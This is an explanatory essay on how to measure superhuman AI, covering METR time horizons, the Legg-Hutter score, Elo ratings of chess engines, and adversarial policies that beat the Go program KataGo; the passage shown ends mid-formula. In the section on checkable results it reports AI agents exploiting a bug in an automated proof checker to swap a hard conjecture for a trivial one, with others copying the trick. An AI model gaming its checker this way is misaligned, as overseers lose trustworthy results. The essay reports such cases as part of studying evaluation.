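# Candidate measures of superhuman intelligence: games, resource contests and mathematical achievement compared

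## What a measure of superhuman intelligence must do

A measure of superhuman intelligence is a test or score that can rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems that already do better than the best humans. For most of the field's history, researchers gave AI systems examinations, board games or programming jobs and reported how close they came to human results. This works as long as people are ahead. Once a system does a task better than the best humans, comparing it with a human score shows that it is ahead but not by how much. A system slightly better than any person can then get the same result as one that is vastly better. This is a problem for forecasters, who lose the number they were projecting forward when they most want it.

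The proposed replacements are tasks whose outcome people can observe without using a human expert as the standard. They include strategy games, which are the oldest, contests in which agents compete for a limited resource (such as territory, money or customers), and mathematics. A system can be very good at any of these without being very intelligent in general, so each needs an argument for why it should count as a proxy.

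### How human-referenced tests run out

According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), the field often uses human performance as its "primary yardstick", in language understanding as well as in Go and StarCraft. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses chess to show why this approach eventually fails. Suppose someone in 1970 wants to track the progress of chess programs. The best one, Mac Hack VI, plays decently and wins some tournaments, but is no match for a grandmaster. The obvious method is to have grandmasters grade whether it finds the best move, or at least avoids blunders. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, ranking programs basically in line with their real strength. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the moves that win. A decade later every engine was better than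 the best humans, and human grades would have been meaningless.

The grades in this story do something worse than level off. A move that is better than the grandmaster's own choice goes down as a mistake, so beyond a certain strength the better engine can get the lower mark. Manheim's medical cases have the same shape. A system that finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one will appear to have raised a false alarm, unless somebody checks a year later whether the patient fell ill. If the system recommends a treatment that doctors believe to be wrong, they will refuse it, and then there is no outcome to check. (Manheim keeps the word "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans, but his argument goes through for systems that are merely better.)

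Where answers are clearly right or wrong, scores hit a ceiling rather than invert. Manheim points to contest mathematics and contest programming, where the strongest people and the strongest models both get perfect scores. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation also happens faster than it used to. Language models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, an early set of mathematics problems, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), whereas frontier models now score very high on new mathematics sets on the day of their release.

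One fix is to define the human reference more precisely. "Human level" depends on which people sat which test, so *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes scales on which each level stands for a share of the whole human population. Level 0 is a question nearly everyone gets right, and level 5 is one that about one person in B⁵ gets right, where B is a base that the researchers fit to human test results. This improves measurement of systems within the human range, but levels beyond that range would need a population larger than the world's. If B were 10, for example, level 10 would mean one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

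Human working time looks like a better measure, because a task can always be longer. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it in its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as each task's length. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success for each task length, and reads off the length at which that probability is 50%. The result describes how long the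 tasks take humans, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

Without enough tasks that the model fails, the method cannot fix the upper end of the curve, and its estimate becomes very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. This was after METR (2026) had expanded its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that errors in the human times probably also push the 50% horizons of the strongest models upward. One correction would cut those horizons by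 about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

The 16-hour limit comes from that task suite, not from the idea of measuring time horizons. METR published further measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated plot includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. That may well be a fair verdict on present models, but the staff are now in the same position as Manheim's grandmasters, and their marks will be informative only while they judge evaluations better than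 the models do.

### A definition without humans in it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, take the opposite course and define intelligence without reference to people. Their measure, now usually called the Legg-Hutter score, is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

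The agent $\pi$ is formally just a rule that turns everything the agent has seen, done and received so far into probabilities for its next action, so the definition applies whatever the agent's internal workings. Each $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards. Since the rewards determine what counts as doing well, an environment is also a task. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could in principle simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and Legg and Hutter put an upper bound on it.

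The remaining term, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, is the weight given to each environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

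In theory, this measure does what the problem requires. Its scale runs from trivial programs up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, and human level has no special place on it. But nobody can compute the measure, because it depends on $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the environment $\mu$. Finding a short program gives an upper bound on $K(\mu)$, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell in advance which ones (the halting problem).

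Two lesser objections would remain even if that one were resolved. First, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the weights do too. Second, it isn't obvious that the average over all computable worlds is the one that matters in this world. Legg and Hutter partly answer the second objection by suggesting that complexity be measured relative to some body of background knowledge, such as Wikipedia.

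They also suggest a practical version that runs the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's variant, which accounts for running time and is computable. The C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles similar to those in an IQ test, already uses Levin's variant, and people have taken it with sensible results. But somebody has to choose the sample, and any sample leaves some environments out. Anyone who wants to rank real systems therefore has to pick observable tasks and argue that they represent the rest.

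### Beating ten thousand experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human level, uses the Legg-Hutter score as theoretical backing (Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the report) and adds a more concrete description of artificial superintelligence (ASI). As a rough guide, an ASI reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so at least ten times faster, on virtually all tasks of human interest. This bar is well above superhuman general intelligence in the ordinary sense, which requires only that a system beat the best humans across nearly all tasks.

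The experts in the comparison have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard for "better than humans" would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

This definition is serviceable, but it is unworkable as a test. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks", with long time-scales and massive human involvement. Ten thousand people working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 200 million hours to produce one result on one task. By comparison, METR's suite became unreliable at 16 hours. The year 2010 is another obstacle, because any experts recruited now would know about later developments. Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition under which a system is superintelligent if adding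 a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to the result. That could at least be tried, but they set it aside, partly because it sets the bar even higher.

### Absolute and relative measures

An absolute measure, such as GSM8K, scores a system on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Results from different years are comparable as long as the answers don't leak into training data. However, someone has to know the answers, and the highest possible score is 100%.

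A relative measure scores systems by how they do against one another. Chess escaped the trap Manheim describes because engines play each other, so nobody has to know what the best move was. He writes that we know from such results that chess programs became wildly better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. A grandmaster might not have been able to tell this just from playing the engines.

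The usual relative measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human chess players. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score between them:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings, and $E_A$ is the share of the game points player A is expected to score, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. Equal ratings give 50%. A rating lead of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 91%. After each game, a player gains rating points for doing better than predicted and loses them for doing worse.

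The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change its predictions, and a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players who produced it. The formula also assumes that differences in strength add up, which can be false for a given game. A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.16. If A leads B by 200 and B leads C by 200, then A's odds against C should be 3.16 × 3.16, or about ten to one, even if the two have never met.

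A gap of 200 Elo points also doesn't stand for a fixed amount of ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI research has no interval scale, on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature. On any benchmark, a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. Elo points are evenly spaced in the odds of winning a particular game, which is more than most benchmarks offer, but this doesn't answer Lewis's objection. A higher score is still some evidence that a system is better, even if nobody can say how much better.

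### Five requirements

Not everything in the theoretical ideal is worth insisting on, but five requirements seem hard to give up.

A measure needs headroom, meaning a gap between the best current score and the highest possible score. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which he says already have fewer accidents than human drivers. Because they keep to the speed limit, we don't learn whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

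A measure of superhuman intelligence should rank systems consistently. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. If C beats A instead, the results are intransitive, and no single ranking fits all of them. For example, a Go program that defeats champions but loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat cannot be ranked consistently.

A measure of intelligence, unlike a measure of skill, must cover many kinds of task. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

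People must also be able to check the results, even those they could not have produced. A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, meets this requirement unusually well because a simple program can verify every step, even in an argument no human would have found. But the checker has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick.

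The easier a measure is to check, the narrower it tends to be. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored tests select for clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work, which makes AI systems look more capable than they are. The size of that distortion is disputed, but the direction seems right, because the easier a result is to verify automatically, the less it resembles a decision about what to work on next.

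Finally, a measure should separate ability from resources, above all from the compute budget, the amount of computation a system may spend on a task. A chess engine that gets an hour per move will generally beat an identical copy that gets one second, and so earn a different rating. The Legg-Hutter score depends only on reward, not on the computation used, so its top scorer can be an agent that no computer could run. Leaving out computation is right for some purposes, such as judging the threat an attacker poses to a city, but a forecaster needs to know whether a gain came from a better system or from more computation. Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test, so a measure should separate its effect from the model's ability too.

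### The candidates on the table

Genewein and colleagues say that researchers can already assess superhuman performance on individual problems such as chess. They call designing a finite, practical benchmark for *general* superhuman intelligence "an unsolved open problem". They expect that without one, forecasts would become more uncertain and AI progress could slow because developers could no longer tell which of their changes were improvements.

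Their research agenda lists four approaches. The first is competition in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in matches between chess engines. Competition gives a system opponents at its own level as long as it has rivals, but a game tests only a narrow range of abilities. An older proposal, the Turing Ratio, tried to fix that by applying chess-style ratings to many tasks. Legg and Hutter judged it incomplete because it did not settle which tasks to include or how much each should count.

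AI systems could also write the tests, for instance by searching for the smallest set of problems that best distinguishes two agents. Such tests could keep pace as the systems improve, if someone can verify the problems and the answers. Compression tests, which score how briefly a system can encode data, are closest to the theory behind the Legg-Hutter score.

The last measures on the list are economic indicators, either productivity gains or how efficiently a system uses resources. Productivity is broad and, in a loose sense, has no maximum, but a firm's output also depends on its capital, customers and luck. The report discusses open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, similarly. A system probably needs general intelligence to make progress on them, but feedback is rare, so evaluations are slow and their measurements of progress are noisy.

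## Chess engines rated against one another

Chess is the clearest case in which measurement continued after machines surpassed the best humans. Chess engines (programs that choose moves) surpassed the world champion about twenty years ago, and their developers can still find out which of two versions is stronger, and roughly by how much. They have engines play each other in enormous numbers of games and convert the results into Elo ratings.

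### The lists and the championship

The best-known ratings come from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL (2026), run by a handful of volunteers. Their blitz list of 16 May 2026 is based on 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs. Each side gets the equivalent of two minutes, plus one second per move, on a desktop processor from 2013. The engines start from a general book of openings and may not calculate during the opponent's turn. A program called Bayeselo then estimates the ratings that best fit all the results. Stockfish 17.1, a free engine developed by volunteers, came first with a rating of 3792, ahead of Torch with 3785 and Obsidian with 3778.

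These ratings have margins of error of 10 to 14 points, so the order is less certain than it looks. For each engine, the list gives a "likelihood of superiority", which CCRL (2008) explained as the chance that the engine is really better than the one directly below it. This was 83.3% for Stockfish over Torch and 66.5% for Obsidian over fourth-placed PlentyChess.

In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), engines work their way up through divisions, and the best two in the top division meet in a Superfinal. Under TCEC rules, this match consists of 100 games from 50 set openings, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. In Season 27, the average game lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Season 29 ended in April 2026 with Stockfish beating a newcomer, Reckless, 59–41, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC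 title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. By the Elo formula, a 59% score corresponds to a rating lead of about 63 points.

The rules of the game settle who won, so chess meets the requirement that people can check results they could not have produced.

### Why 3792 is not a human rating

Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any human has had. Ratings compare players only within one pool, as the chess website Lichess tells its users, and Carlsen doesn't play in CCRL's. The 910-point gap between his rating and Stockfish's 3792 therefore doesn't measure how much better Stockfish is. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* similarly warns buyers of its engine that engine ratings are based purely on games between computers.

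The same engine can have different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, and 3829 in Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces. On CCRL's slower list for ordinary chess, Stockfish has a rating of about 3650. The 443-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings comes mostly from the separate pools and from where each list set its zero, so it doesn't measure how well Stockfish plays.

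The statistical method used to calculate ratings also stretches or shrinks the scale. Rebel 13 (2021), a computer-chess website, compared CCRL with CEGT, a rival list that uses a program called Ordo instead of Bayeselo. Between 2006 and 2021, the top rating rose by 585 points on CCRL and by 778 on CEGT. A forecaster projecting Elo points per year would therefore have got a slope about a third steeper from CEGT than from CCRL, for much the same progress. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman wrote in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that the two lists roughly agree around 3500, but that CCRL rates engines of strong-amateur standard some 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT does. He suspected that the truth lay in between.

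Games against humans could in principle link the engine and human rating scales, but a human who loses every game provides very little information about the size of the gap. A handicap gives a better measure. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Although this is an estimate rather than a match result, it conveys the gap better than the difference between ratings on two unrelated scales.

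### The ceiling

With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody has proved which holds for the starting position, but most experts believe it is a draw. If so, even a perfect player can win only if its opponent makes a mistake serious enough to lose. As engines make fewer such mistakes, more of their games are drawn and their ratings get closer together.

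Suppose engine A plays 100 games against engine B, wins 4 and draws 96. It has not lost once. Its score is 4 + 48 = 52 points, or 52%, and the Elo formula turns that into a lead of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 14 \text{ points.}$$

The uncertainty depends on how much the individual results vary. The average squared result is (4 × 1 + 96 × 0.25)/100 = 0.28, and subtracting the squared average, 0.52² = 0.2704, leaves a variance of 0.0096. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.098 per game, and the standard error over 100 games is a tenth of that, or just under one percentage point. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so A's lead is 14 points with a standard error of about 7. One more or one fewer win would change the lead by 3 or 4 points.

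More games would shrink the error but not enlarge the lead. If a share *d* of the games between two engines are draws, the stronger one can at best win all the others, which limits its lead to

$$\Delta_{\max} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-d/2}{d/2}.$$

When half the games are draws, the rating gap can be at most 191 points. The limit falls to 35 points when 90% are draws, and to 14 at 96%, as in the example. If its opponent can already hold the draw, an engine could get much better at finding deep ideas without improving its results.

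### How close the engines are

Draws become much more common towards the top of CCRL's blitz list. Engines rated around 2600 draw about a quarter of their games, those around 3000 about a third, and the top eight between 75% and 90%. Most engines on the list face opponents near their own strength. The forum thread *CCRL draw percentage?* gives draw rates of 48% to 60% for leading engines of 2015 and 2016, though the opposition may have been different.

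Stockfish rarely loses to other engines. It scored 62.2% on the blitz list with 74.8% draws, which implies about 25% wins and 0.4% losses, or around a dozen defeats in 3,086 games. Its opponents were rated 76 points lower on average, and a perfect player would presumably beat it more often. If a perfect player beat Stockfish ten times as often and drew the rest, it would win 4 games in every hundred and draw 96, which corresponds to a lead of 14 rating points. The factor of ten is a guess, and the true one could be much larger.

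The order of the top engines has begun to look accidental. Torch led the Fischer random list with 4090 in December 2025 (CCRL, 2025). Stockfish 18 led with 4103 by the following March (CCRL, 2026), and in September Banks had Reckless ahead with 4101. Stockfish 18 had meanwhile slipped to 4093, though the program hadn't changed. The same thing has happened in ordinary chess. Barua (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, complained that the slow list ranked Stockfish 17 below version 16.1, and 16.1 below a build from June 2023. He concluded that the site had become unreliable. More likely, the real differences between versions had become smaller than the noise, since Stockfish's developers found version 17 up to 46 points stronger than version 16 in their own tests.

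In correspondence chess, players may consult engines and often have days for a move. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw, as one would expect if the best available play were close to perfect. Decisive games still occur at lower levels, even at about five days per move.

Endgame tablebases are databases, built by working backwards from checkmate, that contain the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces on the board. In these positions, an engine's moves can be judged right or wrong in absolute terms, without an opponent. My TCEC Experience records that 34% of games in the Season 27 Superfinal stopped because the position had reached a tablebase. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and nobody expects to extend the tables anywhere near that far.

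The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated a perfect player's rating at roughly 3600 by relating human players' ratings to the average size of their errors and extending the line to zero error. Engines on several lists have passed that number, but the lists use different scales, so this doesn't refute his estimate. I'm more worried by the assumption that perfect play has a single rating. A perfect player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and in a level position many moves meet that condition. A perfect player that exchanged pieces at every opportunity would never lose, but it might draw with engines that Stockfish beats, and so finish below Stockfish on the list.

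There is also good evidence that engines still make serious mistakes. When two engines play the same opening twice, switching sides, perfect play would give White the same result in both games, so the pair would end level. Any pair that does not end level contains at least one error that changed a result. Stockfish won the Season 29 Superfinal by 18 points, and each pair can add at most two to that margin, so at least nine of the 50 pairs contained such an error. These were two of the strongest engines, playing long games on very powerful hardware. However, the openings were deliberately difficult, and the same engines might make far fewer such errors from the normal starting position.

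In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. Their program searched forward from the start until it reached positions in a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces. Two programs that follow the solution will always draw, so games from the starting position cannot rank them. Chess is much harder to solve, with more than 10⁴⁴ positions compared with about 5 × 10²⁰ in checkers, so chess ratings will probably stop being useful long before anyone has a proof.

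### Ways around the draws

TCEC reduces draws mainly by starting games from openings that give one side a clear advantage. Checkers tournaments addressed the same problem earlier by choosing the opening moves by lot. Chessdom's table of Stockfish's Superfinal wins shows 81 draws in 100 games in each of Seasons 14 and 16, but only 36 in Season 29.

Decisive games are not necessarily informative. If the opening gives White too large an advantage, each engine wins its game as White and the pair is level again. *Season 27 superfinal games 71-80* (My TCEC Experience, 2024) describes five consecutive pairs, four of which ended this way. TCEC names openings that are too draw-prone or too one-sided as the main risk of its approach. The useful positions are close to the border between a draw and a win, where a small mistake by either side changes the result.

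Jeroen Noomen, who selects the Superfinal openings, concluded that he could no longer find that border on his own hardware. In *TCEC 26 superfinal book* (2024), he wrote that around half of his lines for the previous season had turned out much more or much less unbalanced than he had expected. *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (Chessdom, 2025) reports that for Season 28 he and his helpers had Stockfish and other software examine each candidate line for seven to ten minutes on 512 processor threads. Stockfish was also one of the finalists, so the people choosing the openings now depend partly on one competitor's evaluations. That seems tolerable as long as each engine plays both sides of every opening, although an evaluation error shared by the engines could still affect which positions are chosen.

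Whether unbalanced openings measure the same ability is less clear. Stockfish beat Houdini 59–41 in 2018 and Reckless 59–41 in 2026, so the formula gives a lead of 63 points both times. But the first match had 20 wins, 2 losses and 78 draws, and the second had 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws. If one ignores the draws, the odds were 10 to 1 in the first match and less than 2 to 1 in the second, which correspond to leads of 400 and about 100 points. Neither calculation is wrong. They answer different questions, and the choice of openings has a lot to do with which answer looks impressive. (Ignoring draws has its own problem, since 4 wins and no losses would give an infinite lead.)

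Set openings also remove the skill of choosing which kind of position to play. They put more weight on converting an advantage and defending a bad position, and engines may differ in those skills. In the Season 19 Superfinal in 2020, Stockfish and Leela were still level at game 51. The openings then became more unbalanced, and Stockfish turned more of its good positions into wins and won the match by nine points.

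Shorter time limits produce more mistakes, and so more decisive games. Ed Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* (2026), which uses a short time limit, reports that a January 2026 build of Stockfish won 33% of its 27,000 games, drew 62% and lost 5%. Fast games also take little computing time, so testers can play a great many of them. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records that one small change to Stockfish passed its test after 434,784 games, with 111,417 wins and 110,528 losses. This is a gain of about 0.7 Elo points, a smaller difference than most AI benchmarks could detect. However, the test measures play with very little computation, and an improvement that works there may be worth less when the engine has hours to compute.

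Material odds, where the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece, are the oldest remedy and the only one that still lets humans compete. In 2016, the engine Komodo beat grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2½–1½ although he had a different advantage at the start of each game. Larger odds could keep matches against humans close for some time. But an engine that starts a knight down would probably lose unless its opponent makes mistakes, so it does better to avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. Playing well at odds depends partly on exploiting the mistakes that a particular kind of opponent tends to make. That is a real ability, arguably closer to cunning, but the engine that is best at it may not be the best at ordinary chess.

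### What a doubling of computation buys

An engine with more time or a faster processor looks further ahead and plays better. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, who helped to build the chess computer Belle, played versions of it that searched to different depths against each other. Searching one ply (a move by one side) deeper added more than 300 rating points at shallow depths, but only about 120 at greater depths. Each extra ply takes several times as much computation, so the gain from doubling the computation fell from well over 100 points to around 50.

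According to the Stockfish 17 release notes, the engine matches the quality of version 14 at least six times faster, and a factor of six is 2.6 doublings. If each of the three releases since version 14 gained about as much as the last one (up to 46 points), a doubling is now worth roughly 50 points. This is consistent with the shrinking return, because Stockfish's developers test in quick games from unbalanced openings, where gains still show in the results. From balanced openings, an engine that draws 90% of its games against a copy with twice the time cannot be more than 35 points behind it. In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, one contributor suggests that if the rating ignores draws, the gains stop shrinking with longer games and may even grow. If so, part of the shrinkage comes from the rating scale and not from the engines.

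A rating therefore applies to a program running on a particular computer. Banks says CCRL's testers run an older version of Stockfish as a speed test on their own machines and adjust the time limits to match the reference processor. TCEC instead supplies extremely powerful machines, which Chessdom calls "levels above any other setup available publicly".

Neither approach settles the comparison between Stockfish, which runs on ordinary processors, and Leela, which runs a large neural network on graphics cards. When asked about a fair configuration for the two, Schröder (2026) agreed in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* that there isn't one, and added that the same doubt applies to most TCEC finals. The engines could be matched on price or electricity use, but their ranking might depend on which measure is chosen.

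Still, ability is easier to separate from resources in chess than in most fields. Anyone can run the old and new programs on the same machine, or cut the new one's time until they play equally well. A measure such as "six times less computation for the same play" is in some ways better than Elo points, because it doesn't depend on a pool of opponents and forecasters can compare it directly with the growth of computing power.

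### A very good scale for one ability

Chess engines have surpassed humans without the general intelligence that chess was once thought to require. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Humans who play well plan ahead, weigh up alternatives and learn from their mistakes, so it was reasonable to expect that a machine would need the same general abilities. Stockfish is far above every human at chess, but it cannot add up a list of prices or play noughts and crosses. AlphaZero, which beat an earlier version of Stockfish, was somewhat broader because the same learning method also mastered Go and shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game.

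A chess rating therefore can't serve as a measure of superhuman general intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues, for instance, look for across virtually all tasks. I think the example is still valid for its intended purpose, which is to show what a usable scale looks like beyond the human range. The rating lists distinguish systems that no human could tell apart, they come with error bars, and their rankings are mostly consistent, with no anomaly as glaring as the Go programs that lose to much weaker players. But the scale works so well partly because chess is narrow. Its rules are fixed, a game takes minutes, nobody disputes the result, and half a million repetitions are feasible. Few of the tasks that make general intelligence interesting have even two of those properties.

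## Go programs that lose to weaker players

Go has the same advantages as chess for measuring playing strength. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and Go programs have become much stronger since. But in 2022 researchers trained a program that most amateurs can beat, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

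### How to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses those estimates to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move.

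KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker learned similarly, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires a running copy of KataGo but no access to the numbers inside the network. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so it started against an early version and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Later the researchers also gradually increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

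The first attacker induced KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules in force, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a weakness in how KataGo judges the board. It lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until about a move before it loses the whole ring. The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

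The attacker doesn't play Go well. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat both versions of it, the first by more than 250 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. People can also use the attacker's method without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

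### Defences that hold until the next attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it was again winning, taking 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

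Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developers' own, which gave later networks more than twice as much of this training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that it learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

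| Defence | Search by the defended program (visits per move) | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

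Training KataGo on known attacks protected it against those attacks, but not against new ones. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, and then the next attacker found a slightly different ring. People can hardly tell these rings apart, and defending against one is no harder than defending against another. Training a new attacker often took only a small fraction of the computation used to train the defended program, and the attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5%.

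The transformer result shows that the convolutional network is not the only cause. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs. Tseng and colleagues summarise a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect self-play, because a program trained only against itself may never encounter the strategies that would expose its mistakes.

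One attack, listed at 91% in the table, did not use a ring. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where it needed to take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine also learned to use this attack.

### What a cycle does to a rating

A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points under the Elo formula. An attacker that had played only KataGo would therefore be rated about 620 points above it, and the formula would predict that it easily beats every human. If it had played mostly amateurs, its rating would be very low, and the formula would predict that it almost never beats KataGo. No single rating would correctly predict its results against both humans and KataGo.

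Suppose A beats B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. Each player scores 90% against one opponent and 10% against the other, which averages to 50% if all pairs play equally often. Elo then gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. More games would shrink the error bars on the ratings but would not correct the predictions.

Elo's prediction gets worse if somebody enters a second copy of C, because B then has two opponents it usually beats and A has two it usually loses to. If every pair still plays equally often, and the two copies split their games against each other, Elo rates B 144 points above A and predicts that B will win 70% of its games against A, when it actually wins 10%.

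Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, separate the part of the results that a rating can express from the part that it can't. They first convert each win rate into the rating lead it would imply on its own, so that 90% becomes 382 points. Then they write the lead of player *i* over player *j* as

$$L_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}.$$

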